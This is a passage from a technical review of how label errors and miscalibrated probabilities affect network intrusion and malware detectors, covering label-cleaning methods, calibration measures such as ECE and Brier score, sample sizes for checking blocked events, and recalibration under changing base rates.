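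The correction also assumes that r1 is the same for every attack. If labellers always recognise password guessing and never recognise a new form of data theft, password guessing already scores 1 and data theft scores 0. Dividing both by 0.7 raises the first score above 1, which is impossible, and leaves the second at 0. No adjustment of the scores can recover an attack type that labellers never recognise, so the team has to find those events and relabel them.

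### A perfect detector with 50% recall

Wrong labels in the test data can make a detector look better or worse than it is. In the running example, labellers who mark 0.1% of benign events as attacks add about 100 false attack labels a day to the 100 correct ones. A perfect detector flags only the real attacks, so its measured recall is about 50%.

Attacks mislabelled as benign lower measured precision. If labellers call 30 of 100 attacks benign, a perfect detector flags all 100 and the test counts 30 of them as false alarms. Measured recall is 100% and measured precision is 70%. A team that sees this may raise the threshold to remove "false alarms" that are real attacks.

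A test can overstate a detector's accuracy when the detector and the labels share the same mistakes. The ordinary detector in the running example raises 95 correct alerts and about 100 false ones. Suppose labellers mark 100 benign events as attacks, and these are exactly the 100 that the detector wrongly flags, perhaps because both rely on the same outdated rule. All 195 alerts then count as correct, so measured precision is 100% and measured recall is 97.5%, although about half the alerts are false. If the labellers had instead mislabelled 100 benign events that the detector did not flag, its measured recall would have been 47.5%.

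Rechecking every event on which the detector and the label disagree can expose label errors. With the perfect detector, an analyst who rechecks the 100 unflagged "attacks" will find them benign. But this method misses errors that the detector and the label share, and such errors can be common. Bai and colleagues found that two labelling programs gave the same wrong family name to a quarter of the malware. Some of the rechecked events must therefore be chosen at random, regardless of the detector's verdict and the existing label.

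### How much damage experiments have found

Bai and colleagues then measured how bad labels affect a classifier. They trained two existing programs that sort Android malware into families, using four sets of labels for each, and always tested them against the experts' labels. One of the programs, AndMFC, classified about 97% of the samples correctly after training on the experts' labels, about 60% with ClarAVy's, about 54% with AVClass2's, and about 44% with Kaspersky's. The other program's results were almost the same, so the choice of labels mattered far more than the choice of classifier.

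They then tested whether the number of errors or their pattern was to blame. For each source of labels, they took the samples it had assigned to a family and replaced some of the experts' labels with wrong ones, at the source's error rate. In one version they chose the wrong family at random, and in the other they followed the source's usual confusions, such as Cerberus for Godfather. The table gives AndMFC's macro-F1, the average of the families' F1 scores, which gives rare and common families equal weight.

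| Training labels | At Kaspersky's error rate | At ClarAVy's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' labels, no errors | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Wrong families chosen at random | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Wrong families that follow the source's usual confusions | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| The source's actual labels | 0.21 | 0.37 |

In both columns, patterned errors did more damage than the same number of random ones. Random errors scatter Godfather samples over many families, so the correct label can still be in the majority. When the errors all label Godfather samples as Cerberus, that one wrong label competes with the correct one.

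The bottom row overstates the harm somewhat. Experts and antivirus vendors sometimes divide families differently, and Bai and colleagues accept that some conflicts are disagreements about naming. Measures that ignore the names and score only whether related samples stay together fell much less. The tests also used shuffled data, with the weaknesses described in the previous section. The lesson applies by analogy to a detector with only two classes. Each event then has only one possible wrong label, so any pattern in the errors must lie in which events are mislabeled, and this experiment did not vary that separately.

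Amalapuram and colleagues tested the two-class case with their detector, SEED, which trains on a small number of labelled files and then on a few more that analysts label each month. They flipped between 10% and 80% of the labels and measured how well SEED recognised malware in later months. Their score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all possible alarm thresholds, averaged over the months in the same way as the area under time. Random guessing would score about 0.10 on APIGraph, their largest Android collection, because that is the share of malware in it. With correct labels, SEED scored between about 0.92 and 0.94 on APIGraph, depending on how many labels the analysts supplied.

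The table shows the results on APIGraph when 20% of the early data had labels. The last two columns give the scores after Amalapuram and colleagues held back the doubtful labels and retrained with them one month or eleven months later.

| Labels flipped | No delay | Retrained after 1 month | Retrained after 11 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.848 | 0.913 | 0.902 |
| 20% | 0.736 | 0.905 | 0.901 |
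| 40% | 0.455 | 0.889 | 0.868 |
| 60% | 0.125 | 0.883 | 0.847 |
| 80% | 0.087 | 0.877 | 0.806 |

With 60% of labels flipped, SEED was hardly better than guessing, and even with 20% flipped it lost about a fifth of its score. The recovery after one month looks optimistic because the method assumes the labels have become accurate by the time of retraining. The experiment therefore shows that the damage is reversible once correct labels exist, but not that they arrive within a month. The reporting delays that Bai and colleagues measured suggest that correct labels for much new malware take longer. Waiting longer also lowers the score, as the last column shows, because the detector works without those labels for eleven months.

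On a collection of Windows files, with 5% of the early data labeled, the score fell less sharply and less regularly, from 0.779 with 10% of labels flipped to 0.647 with 80% flipped. Over 40% of those files are malware, so guessing would score about 0.4, which left the score less room to fall.

Zhao and colleagues provide the most direct evidence from networks. They studied detectors that have to learn a new type of attack from only a few labelled flows, as any team's detector must in the first days of a new campaign. Each wrong label changes what the detector learns much more when it has a handful of examples than when it has thousands. Their system, NAFN, first removes flows whose labels look wrong. It then uses the remaining flows, along with some information from older and better-known classes, to estimate the new attack's features, and generates artificial examples to replace the flows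 it removed.

They tested it on three public collections, one of general network traffic and two of traffic from internet-connected devices, with 10% to 50% of the new attacks' labels wrong. The largest gain from cleaning was a 52% increase in F1 for new attacks, compared with the same system without it. The experiment covers the case where cleaning ought to matter most, so it is weaker evidence about a detector that retrains on millions of flows from everyday traffic, where one in a thousand is an attack.

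### How cleaning methods find suspect labels

Rechecking every label is impossible at 80 a day, so several methods use a model to pick out suspect labels. In the best known, confident learning, the team first divides its training data into parts and trains several models, each on some of the parts. For every event, the team then averages the predictions of only those models that were not trained on that event. If an event is labeled "benign" and the average attack probability is 0.97, the label has a probability of only 0.03, and the event goes near the top of the list to recheck.

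The full method also accounts for models being more confident about some classes than others. It calculates the average attack probability of all events labelled as attacks, say 0.60, and flags a benign-labelled event only if its attack probability reaches that level. It does the same for the benign class. The team can then relabel the flagged events, drop them, or pass them to an analyst.

Differential training, which Xu and colleagues developed for security data, finds label errors from the way a model learns. *When Label Noise Meets Class Imbalance* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises the method as processing the training data in different ways and comparing the resulting losses, which are the penalties a model incurs for predictions that don't match the labels. For example, a team might train one model on all the data and an identical one on a random part of it, and record each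 event's loss in both. The losses of correctly labelled events tend to follow a common pattern, because other events support the same conclusion. A wrong label lacks this support, so the model fits it late or only by memorising it. An outlier test picks out the events whose losses don't follow the pattern, and the method corrects their labels.

Both methods treat an event as suspect when the model gives its label a low probability. They also flag genuine attacks of rare types, because the training data contain few similar events. The model therefore gives these attacks a low attack probability and incurs a high loss, as it would for a benign event mislabelled as an attack. Chibane and colleagues illustrate this with 100 artificial points, 90 in one class and 10 in the other, with five wrong labels in each. A simple method that orders labels by the model's confidence placed all ten points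 in the smaller class at the bottom, including the correctly labelled ones.

Dropping the least trusted events could do serious harm at realistic base rates. In the running example, dropping the least trusted 1% of a day's events removes 1,000 events, ten times the number of real attacks. In the worst case, these include all 100 attacks, and the next model trains on a day of data that contains no attacks.

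Zhang and colleagues designed their system, RoMaC, to address this conflict between wrong labels and rare classes. They took 11,455 Android malware samples from 74 families, the largest 119 times the size of the smallest. They disguised between 30% and 70% of the samples with a tool that encrypts text or renames parts of a program, which causes antivirus engines to assign the wrong family. RoMaC trains a model briefly, then removes the labels of the 10% of samples with the highest running-average loss. It keeps those samples and uses the model to propose new labels, but gives proposed labels for rare families only a tenth of the usual weight, since these are often wrong even when the model is confident. Finally, it combines six models that give different weights to rare families.

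With 30% of samples disguised by encrypted text, RoMaC reached a macro-F1 of 0.803, compared with 0.645 for an ordinary neural network. On the rare families alone, the scores were 0.672 and 0.509. However, the ordinary network scored only 0.658 when no samples were disguised, so the added label errors had lowered its score very little, and most of RoMaC's advantage must come from its better treatment of rare families. When Zhang and colleagues disguised 70% of the samples, the advantage shrank, with scores of 0.528 and 0.442. The family names treated as correct may also contain errors, because they came from AVClass, whose successor AVClass2 disagreed with the experts on 43% of the samples it named in the study by Bai and colleagues.

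The most useful result for other detectors is that RoMaC did worse when it set aside more labels. With 40% of samples disguised, its macro-F1 was 0.698 when it set aside 10% of the labels, 0.644 at 30% and 0.433 at 50%. Setting aside 30% did worse than 10% even though, by the estimates that Zhang and colleagues use, somewhat more than a quarter of the labels were wrong. The extra suspects included too many correct labels. Bai and colleagues also found that selection could be too strict when they kept only the labels with the highest ClarAVy confidence. Stricter selection improved accuracy throughout, but macro-F1 fell once they kept fewer than about 60% of the samples, because rare families dropped out.

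### Whether to calibrate the model first

If a model is too unsure about the rare class, calibrating its probabilities before using them to check labels should make the check fairer. Chibane and colleagues tested this on 19 text and tabular datasets, none from intrusion detection, whose labels came from simple rules and had error rates from 3% to 50%. They ran four methods for finding wrong labels, including a version of confident learning, with and without calibration. They then removed the flagged examples, trained a new classifier on the rest and measured its loss on clean test data.

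Calibration improved all four methods by a statistically significant margin. Without it, the methods removed a disproportionate number of examples from the smaller classes, but calibration made the removal rates for small and large classes about equal. One of the datasets consists of text messages, about 10% of them spam. The five messages that the uncalibrated method ranked as most likely to be mislabelled were all labelled "spam", and three of those labels were correct. After calibration, the top suspects included spam that the labelling rules had missed.

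These gains came from calibrating on clean labels. When Chibane and colleagues calibrated on labels with the same kinds of errors as the training data, calibration made the results worse about as often as it improved them. This fits the formula above, since a model calibrated on labels that miss 30% of attacks will learn to give a probability of 0.70 to traffic that is certainly an attack.

A few dozen clean examples were enough to help, and the benefit levelled off after a few hundred. Such small numbers may not be enough for a network team, because a hundred events drawn at random from the running example would usually contain no attacks. The team would have to add confirmed attacks deliberately, then correct the probabilities to account for the attacks being overrepresented. Chibane and colleagues also used clean data to choose how many suspects to remove, between 10% and 90%. A team without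 such data would have to guess.

Calibrating first is therefore worthwhile if the team has a clean set that includes attacks. It makes the list of suspected label errors fairer, but the list will still contain genuine attacks, so deleting its entries automatically remains unsafe. A cautious team would use the list to decide which events analysts recheck, and would keep a separate list for each label so that the rare class can't crowd out the other. Rechecking events labelled "benign" may uncover attacks that the next model would otherwise learn to ignore. A suspect "attack" should stay in the training data until a person has looked at it, because it may be the only example of its kind.

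## Measuring whether confidence can be trusted

A detector that cuts connections automatically acts on a score it computes, such as an attack probability above 0.90. A team with reliable labels for some of the detector's events can test its calibration and its error ranking, though the detector may pass only one of these tests. Error ranking is how well low confidence identifies wrong predictions.

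### Calibration of attack probability and of confidence

The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting, where one dry day doesn't prove an 80% chance of rain wrong. Nobody can judge a detector's calibration from a single alert either, because it is a property of groups of events. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, set out the formal conditions. A detector's attack probabilities are calibrated if, for every value s,

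P(event is an attack | attack probability = s) = s

Its confidence is calibrated if, for every value c,

P(predicted class is correct | confidence = c) = c

Silva Filho and colleagues describe the two conditions as equivalent when there are only two classes. The first does imply the second, but the reverse fails, because confidence pools the events a detector flags with those it dismisses. Here are 1,000 events with a confidence of 0.90:

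| Prediction | Attack probability | Events | Attacks | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.90 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Benign | 0.10 | 900 | 50 | 850 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

The detector is right on 900 of 1,000 events, which matches its average confidence. But only half of the events it gives an attack probability of 0.90 are attacks. Its slight underconfidence in many benign predictions offsets its large overconfidence in a few alarms.

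*Beyond temperature scaling* (Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar problem in an image classifier. After a standard correction, the classifier's confidence was close enough to its accuracy to pass a statistical test at the 1% level. But its probabilities for one class were off in the same direction throughout the range, and it clearly failed a test that examined each class separately. The attack probability is therefore the number to check in a detector that blocks attacks.

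### Drawing and reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram shows how well a detector is calibrated. To draw one, a team takes labelled events that were not used in training, sorts them by the detector's predicted attack probability and divides them into bins. Each bin becomes a point, with its average predicted probability on the horizontal axis and the share of its events that were attacks on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated detector's points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. A point below the diagonal means the predicted probabilities in that bin were too high.

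Silva Filho and colleagues illustrate this with 123 rain forecasts from 1920. Rain followed 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, so that point lies above the diagonal and those forecasts were a little too low. If the points lie below the diagonal at low probabilities and above it at high ones, the detector is underconfident and its probabilities are too close to the middle. The opposite pattern indicates overconfidence.

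Some diagrams place each point at the centre of its bin instead of at the bin's average predicted probability, which can make a calibrated model look wrong by up to half a bin's width. This distortion is serious when attacks are rare. If events in the bin from 0 to 0.1 have an average predicted attack probability of 0.001, as they may, a point drawn at 0.05 would make a calibrated model appear to overestimate that probability fiftyfold.

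The team also has to choose between equal-width bins, which divide the range of probabilities into equal steps, and equal-count bins, which each hold the same number of events. In the running example, with 100,000 events a day and about 195 flagged, ten equal-width bins would put almost everything into the first bin and leave a handful of events in most of the others. Ten equal-count bins would hold 10,000 events each, so the top bin would mix the 195 flagged events with 9,805 unflagged ones. Equal-width bins are more useful here because they keep the alarms separate, but their points need error bars because most bins hold so few events.

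The simplest error bars are Clopper–Pearson intervals, which treat the attacks in a bin like heads in a series of coin tosses. Consistency resampling is more accurate. It repeatedly resamples the scores and simulates outcomes from them to show how far a perfectly calibrated detector would fall from the diagonal by chance.

### Reducing the diagram to one number

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between the points and the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its number of events:

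ECE = sum over bins of (n / N) × |observed share of attacks − average attack probability|

Here n is the number of events in the bin and N the total. For confidence, the formula is the same, with the share of correct predictions in place of the share of attacks and average confidence in place of average attack probability. The equal-count version gives every bin the same weight. The class-wise version calculates the error for each class in turn, treating all other classes as one, and averages the results:

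class-wise ECE = (1 / K) × sum of the ECEs of the K classes

With only two classes, attack and benign, the class-wise version adds nothing, since a 5-point error in one probability means an equal error in the other. It is useful for a detector that also classifies attacks by type. Some papers also report the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin, but a bin with a single event can determine it.

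All these measures depend on how the probabilities are binned. Suppose a detector gives 100 events an attack probability of 0.55 and another 100 events 0.95, and 75 in each group are attacks. With ten equal-width bins, each group has its own bin, and the gap between the average probability and the share of attacks is 0.20 in both, so the ECE is 0.20. With two bins, all 200 events fall into the upper one, where both values are 0.75, so the ECE is zero. Very narrow bins overstate the error. If every event had its own bin, even a perfectly calibrated probability of 0.50 would always show a gap of 0.50, because a single event either is an attack or isn't.

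For this reason, *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) treats ECE as a tool for comparison, not a guarantee. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, add that ECE is sensitive to small test sets. Kull and colleagues show how to test whether an ECE is larger than chance would produce. They draw artificial labels from the model's own probabilities, calculate the ECE against those labels, and repeat this 10,000 times. For the image classifier above, 170 of the 10,000 artificial ECEs were higher than the real one, a p-value of 0.017.

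Two other measures need no bins. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the attack probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for an attack and 0 for a benign event:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Log loss is the average of −log(q), where q is the probability the detector gave to the event's true class. Like squared error, it is better when lower and is a proper scoring rule, which means that reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. If the detector gives a real attack a probability of one in a thousand, the squared error is about 1, and at one in a million it is still about 1. Log loss, using natural logarithms, rises from 6.9 to 13.8, and it becomes infinite at a probability of zero. It therefore does more to expose attacks to which the detector gave a probability near zero, though a few wrong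 labels can dominate the average.

The Brier score also splits into two parts. Group together the events that share an attack probability s, and let r be the share of attacks in the group. Averaged over all events,

Brier score = average of (s − r)² + average of r(1 − r)

The first part is calibration loss, which replacing every s with the right r would remove. The second part, refinement loss, comes from attacks and benign events having the same score. No correction of the probabilities can remove it, because the detector has not told those events apart.

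### Why a low average misleads when attacks are rare

In a simplified version of the running example, the detector gives only two scores. Of 100,000 events, 99,900 are benign and receive an attack probability near zero. The other 100 receive an attack probability of 0.99, but only 50 of them are attacks. The gap between confidence and accuracy for those 100 is 0.49, but they make up a thousandth of all events, so the ECE is about 0.0005. If the detector blocks everything above 0.90, half of the events it blocks are benign, even though an ECE this low would be reported as excellent calibration.

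The number of bins hardly affects the ECE in this case, and ten equal-count bins give the same value. But a diagram with those bins would hide the problem, because the 100 alarms share a bin with 9,900 harmless events, which shrinks the largest visible gap from 0.49 to 0.005.

The table compares this detector with two alternatives. One gives the same 100 events a calibrated probability of 0.50 and still flags them. The other gives every event the base rate of 0.0005 and flags nothing. The last column shows the average confidence of the wrong predictions, following a measure from *Too Sure to Be Safe* (2026), a study of anomaly detection in computer logs.

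| Attack probability | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 for the 100 events | 0.00049 | 0.00049 | 0.0023 | 0.99 |
| 0.50 for the 100 events | 0 | 0.00025 | 0.0007 | 0.50 |
| 0.0005 for every event | 0 | 0.00050 | 0.0043 | 0.9995 |

The detector that treats every event alike has a perfect ECE, better than that of a detector that has found all 50 attacks. The proper scoring rules rank the useless detector last, but the Brier scores in the first and last rows differ by only 2%. All the Brier scores are small because attacks are rare, so a Brier score means little unless it is compared with b × (1 − b), the score for stating the base rate b every time.

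*Too Sure to Be Safe* treats high average confidence on errors as a sign of systematic overconfidence. This interpretation fits the first row but not the last, where the detector is calibrated and all 50 of its errors have a confidence of 0.9995. When attacks are this rare, even a calibrated detector will classify any attack that looks ordinary as benign with high confidence. High average confidence on errors therefore doesn't establish miscalibration, but it is a useful warning that analysts won't find those attacks by reviewing low-confidence predictions.

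### Checking the events that trigger action

The remedy is to measure calibration among the events that trigger action. A team takes a random sample of the connections its detector has blocked, has analysts check them without seeing the attack probabilities, and compares the share that were real attacks with the average attack probability. In the simplified example, 50% were real attacks, while the average probability was 99%. If there are enough blocked connections, the team should repeat the comparison for those just above the threshold, because errors are likely to be concentrated there and an average over all blocked connections can hide them.

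For a rough 95% confidence interval, the number of checks needed is

n = 3.84 × p(1 − p) / w²

where p is the expected share of attacks and w the acceptable error on either side. With p at 50%, the team needs about 96 checks to get within 10 percentage points and about 385 to get within 5. The formula breaks down when p is close to 0 or 1, where an exact Clopper–Pearson interval is safer.

Catching gross overconfidence takes very few checks, but confirming that a detector is as reliable as claimed takes far more. If 10 of 20 checked blocks are attacks, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 27% to 73%, which rules out a claimed accuracy of 99%. The table gives the number of randomly chosen blocks a team must check to be 95% confident that the share of correct blocks is at least the figure on the left.

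| Share of correct blocks to confirm | Checks needed if none is wrong | Checks needed if one is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Amalapuram and colleagues put a typical analyst's capacity at about 80 events a day. At that rate, one person needs just under four days to confirm 99% and 37 working days to confirm 99.9%. The longer check would outlast a monthly update cycle, so the model would change before the check was complete. These figures assume independent events. If 200 of the blocks come from one attack campaign, the detector probably gets them all right or all wrong together, so they provide far less evidence than 200 independent checks. Sampling across many days and campaigns reduces this problem.

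Dismissing an event without human review is also an action, but random checks provide much weaker evidence about dismissals. If analysts check 3,000 randomly chosen dismissed events and find no attacks, the 95% upper limit on the share of attacks is about 0.1%. In the running example, which dismisses 99,805 events each day, that limit would allow about 100 missed attacks a day, although the true number is five. A team can use seeded attacks to measure how often the detector dismisses known techniques, but it cannot expect to verify a stated attack probability of 0.00005 by sampling.

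### A calibrated detector can rank its errors badly

A team can't use calibration alone to decide which predictions to refer to analysts. A detector that gives every event the base rate is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence never varies, so it provides no basis for checking one event before another. Any strictly increasing rescaling of confidence can change the calibration but keeps the events in the same order. For example, squaring changes confidence values of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60 to 0.98, 0.81 and 0.36.

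The risk-coverage curve measures the order directly. Suppose the detector acts only on its most confident predictions and abstains on the rest. Coverage is the share of predictions it acts on, and risk is the share of those that are wrong. Lowering the confidence threshold step by step traces the curve. Here are ten predictions, starting with the most confident:

| Confidence | Prediction | Coverage | Wrong so far | Risk |
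|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| 0.98 | wrong | 20% | 1 of 2 | 0.500 |
| 0.97 | right | 30% | 1 of 3 | 0.333 |
| 0.95 | right | 40% | 1 of 4 | 0.250 |
| 0.93 | right | 50% | 1 of 5 | 0.200 |
| 0.90 | right | 60% | 1 of 6 | 0.167 |
| 0.85 | right | 70% | 1 of 7 | 0.143 |
| 0.80 | right | 80% | 1 of 8 | 0.125 |
| 0.70 | right | 90% | 1 of 9 | 0.111 |
| 0.60 | wrong | 100% | 2 of 10 | 0.200 |

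Referring the event with the least confident prediction to an analyst cuts the risk from 20% to 11%. Each further referral raises the risk again, because it removes a correct prediction and leaves the confident mistake among fewer predictions. If the detector acted only on its two most confident predictions, one would be wrong.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average of the last column, 0.203. Some of this area is unavoidable because full coverage includes the detector's two errors in ten. A perfect ranking would put both errors at the bottom, so the risk would be zero up to 80% coverage, 0.111 at 90% and 0.200 at 100%, giving an area of 0.031. The excess over a perfect ranking (E-AURC) is therefore 0.203 − 0.031 = 0.172.

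Failure AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. For example, two wrong and eight right predictions make 16 pairs. The wrong prediction with a confidence of 0.60 ranks below all eight right ones, and the wrong prediction at 0.98 ranks below only one. Nine of the 16 pairs are therefore in the correct order, which gives a failure AUROC of 0.56.

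The excess area can change while the failure AUROC stays the same. If the errors were in fifth and seventh place instead, the failure AUROC would still be 0.56, but the excess area would drop from 0.172 to 0.101. Herzog and colleagues explain that AURC gives extra weight to confident errors because they remain among the accepted predictions at almost every threshold. With ten predictions, an error in first place adds 0.293 to the area and an error in last place adds 0.010. They therefore prefer the excess area for judging abstention, and use failure AUROC to follow the ranking from month to month because it doesn't depend on the number of errors. They read the excess area alongside F1 because it depends on the error rate.

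On a network, both measures need the same precaution as calibration. The running example makes 105 errors in 100,000 predictions, so the risk over all events is only about 0.1% at full coverage. Among its 195 alarms, the risk at full coverage is 51%. A curve for the alarms alone shows whether referring some of them to analysts would make the remaining blocks safer.

### Why recalibration leaves the ranking alone

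Teams often recalibrate unreliable confidence by fitting a function that converts the detector's scores into more accurate probabilities. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) argue in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that recalibration does little to help a model choose when to abstain.

They start from the best result any ranking could achieve. If a model has accuracy a over all events, perfect ordering would let it accept a share c of them with accuracy

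1 if c ≤ a, and a / c if c > a

The selective-classification gap is the shortfall from this limit. In the ten-event example, a is 0.8, so a perfect ranking would give no errors at 80% coverage. The detector is right on seven of its eight accepted predictions, or 87.5%, so the gap is 12.5 percentage points.

Rabanser and Papernot show that five sources of error together limit how large this gap can be. Some events are ambiguous even with perfect knowledge, the model may be too simple, its confidence may rank events wrongly, the test sample is finite, and training may be imperfect or conditions may have changed. Recalibration with a strictly increasing function doesn't change the ranking, so at any given coverage the detector accepts the same events and makes the same mistakes. In the example, recalibration might lower the confidence of the second prediction from 0.98 to 0.70, but the predictions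 ranked below it would remain below it, and the mistake would stay in second place.

They tested this on three neural networks that classify photographs into 100 categories. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides a network's raw outputs by a single number, improved the ECE of all three but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because averaging can change the order of the predictions. The evidence comes from images, but the core argument is about ordering, so it holds for any detector.

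*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) says in its summary of the same work that recalibration of this kind cannot reduce the gap, but the original paper says temperature scaling can reorder predictions slightly. This reordering can happen only with three or more classes. With two, confidence depends only on the difference between the two raw outputs, and temperature scaling divides that difference by a positive number, which preserves the order. Methods such as histogram binning, which give a range of scores the same probability, can worsen the ranking by creating ties.

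Another exception applies to detectors with two classes. The argument concerns functions that preserve the order of *confidence*, but security teams usually recalibrate the *attack probability*. If a flagged event has an attack probability of 0.95 and a dismissed one has 0.10, their confidences are 0.95 and 0.90. If recalibration lowers the probabilities to 0.60 and 0.01, the confidences become 0.60 and 0.99, which reverses their order. Recalibration can therefore change whether analysts look at alarms or dismissals first. It still can't change the order of the alarms, so if the detector's most confident block is a mistake, that block remains the most confident.

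Recalibration is still worthwhile, because a probability of 0.99 that should be 0.50 leads to bad decisions at any fixed threshold. A team can find out whether the detector's confidence could rank its decisions better by training a second model on checked events to predict which decisions are wrong. Rabanser and Papernot show that if this model identifies errors better than the detector's own confidence does, the ranking has room to improve. The team must test the second model on events it wasn't trained on, since it could have memorised the earlier mistakes. Rabanser and Papernot's framework counts every error equally, so a team that fears missed attacks more than wrong blocks would have to adjust it.

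### A network detector with a calibration error of 0.16%

Bhatnagar, Innan and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Quantum Ensemble Framework for Robust Network Intrusion Detection*, report some of the lowest calibration errors in the field, with an ECE of 0.16% on CICIDS2017 and 0.04% on TON IoT, a collection of data from internet-connected devices. Their detector combines two models designed for quantum computers, which they run on a simulator, and uses an ordinary decision-tree method to make the final prediction. They conclude that the detector's probabilities are well calibrated, which they say matters for uses such as automated response.

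Bhatnagar and colleagues probably did not split their data in time order. They describe an 80/20 split between training and test data without mentioning dates, and they leave traffic drift to future work. Even a split by date would cover only the five days of CICIDS2017.

The base rate was also unrealistic. Their counts of right and wrong predictions cover 350 test events per dataset. On CICIDS2017, 27 of these were attacks, a base rate of 7.7%. On TON IoT, 260 were attacks, or 74%. The base rate in the running example is 0.1%.

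The number of alarms is also too small to support the claim. The detector flagged 27 CICIDS2017 events, of which 22 were attacks, so the exact 95% interval for its precision runs from 62% to 94%. An ECE of 0.16% over 350 events would mean that the gaps between expected and observed counts in the 15 bins added up to about half an event. Even a perfectly calibrated detector would usually have a larger total gap by chance, unless nearly all its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. The ECE may come from a different set of events, but the paper doesn't describe one.

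The Brier score of 6.07% reported on CICIDS2017 raises further doubts, because the error rate was 2.9% and a calibrated detector's expected Brier score cannot exceed its error rate. An event with attack probability p adds p(1 − p) to the expected Brier score and at least the smaller of p and 1 − p to the error rate. Predicting the base rate for every event would have scored 7.1%. Some researchers add up the squared errors for both classes, which doubles the score and would explain most of the discrepancy, but the formula in the paper doesn't do this.

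An ECE of 0.16% is weak evidence that the detector is well calibrated, though none of this shows that it is badly calibrated. *Toward Autonomous and Efficient Cybersecurity* (2025) also reports a low ECE, about 0.02%, for its own network detector in a comparison of reliability. A buyer should ask how many blocked events such a figure is based on and what share of them were attacks.

The base rate matters most for automatic blocking. Suppose the detector by Bhatnagar and colleagues were perfectly calibrated on CICIDS2017, where 7.7% of test events were attacks. On a network where 0.1% of events are attacks, and where attacks and benign events each looked the same as in the test, the odds of an attack at every score would be about 84 times lower. An event scored at 0.90 would then have a true attack probability of about 0.10, so about nine out of ten blocks at that score would cut off legitimate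 traffic.

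## Keeping confidence accurate as conditions change

Calibration depends on the traffic as well as the detector, so a detector that passed every check in the previous section can be poorly calibrated a month later, even if the model has not changed. Changes in the base rate of attacks, in the inputs, and in which inputs indicate an attack each distort the probabilities differently, so a fix for one may not correct another.

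### When attacks become rarer or more common

Teams often calibrate a detector on data with far more attacks than a real network carries, because a realistic sample would contain too few attacks to work with. Suppose half of the calibration data are attacks and the detector gives an event an attack probability of 99%, which is odds of 99 to 1. Because both classes were equally common in that data, a score like this is 99 times as likely for an attack as for a benign event. On a network where 0.1% of events are attacks, benign events outnumber attacks by 999 to 1, so the same score gives odds of 99 to 999, a probability of about 9%.

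With b as the base rate in the calibration data and b′ as the base rate on the network, the general formula is

new odds = old odds × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)]

and the new probability is the new odds divided by one plus the new odds.

The formula holds if the old probabilities were calibrated and each class still produces the same distribution of scores. Attacks may become rarer, but attacks and benign events must each still look as they did in the calibration data. A new attack technique breaks this condition, and so does a software update that makes harmless traffic look more suspicious.

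The formula also shows that small differences between very high stated probabilities can correspond to large differences in the true probability. For the detector calibrated on balanced data, a stated 99.9% corresponds to a true 50% on the network, and a stated 99.99% corresponds to 91%. To block only events with a true attack probability of at least 90%, a team would have to set the threshold at 99.989%. Few calibration sets are large enough to distinguish such values, so it is safer to rely on the random checks of blocked events described in the previous section.

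### When the inputs or their meaning change

A change in the inputs alone may or may not break calibration. In *Expectation Consistency Loss*, Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) derived the exact condition for preserving it, assuming that an event with given features is as likely to be an attack as before. The stated probabilities remain as accurate as before if and only if the average true attack probability among events at each score stays the same. In one constructed example, the inputs shift noticeably, yet a stated 0.75 corresponds to a true 0.50 both before and after.

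On a network, this condition fails when the same score covers kinds of event with different attack rates. Suppose a detector gives a probability of 0.20 to equal numbers of file transfers and remote logins, and that 5% of the transfers and 35% of the logins are attacks. The average is 20%, so the detector is calibrated at that score. If staff then start working from home and logins grow to nine-tenths of these events, the share of attacks at that score rises to 32%, even though neither kind of event has become more dangerous. If 20% of each kind had been attacks from the start, the change in the mix would not have affected calibration.

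A change in what the features mean is harder to correct. Suppose a detector gives 1,000 events a day an attack probability of 0.02, and 20 of them are attacks. An attacker then adds 100 attacks a day with the same features, so 120 of 1,100 events, or 11%, are attacks, but the detector still gives them 0.02. If the network had 100 attacks a day before, the total has doubled, and a base-rate correction would double the odds at every score. That would raise 0.02 only to about 0.04 and make the probabilities at all other scores too high. Only labels for the new events would show which scores the change affected.

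### Repairing the probabilities

Most repairs leave the model unchanged and convert its scores into more accurate probabilities. Several work with log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability. A probability of 0.50 has log-odds of 0, and a probability of 0.99 has log-odds of about 4.6.

Platt scaling fits a curve with two adjustable numbers, a and c:

attack probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × score + c))

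The team scores labelled events that the detector did not train on, then chooses the values of a and c that give the lowest log loss. With a at 0.5 and c at −1, for example, log-odds of 4.6 become 1.3, which lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.79. Fitting two numbers takes relatively little data, but the sample must contain both attacks and benign events. The fitted curve stays fixed, so any drift that changes the share of attacks at a given score will make it wrong. A pure change in the base rate is the easiest to correct because it shifts every event's log-odds by the same amount, so the team can adjust c and keep a. If attacks fall from half of all events to 0.1%, the shift is −6.9.

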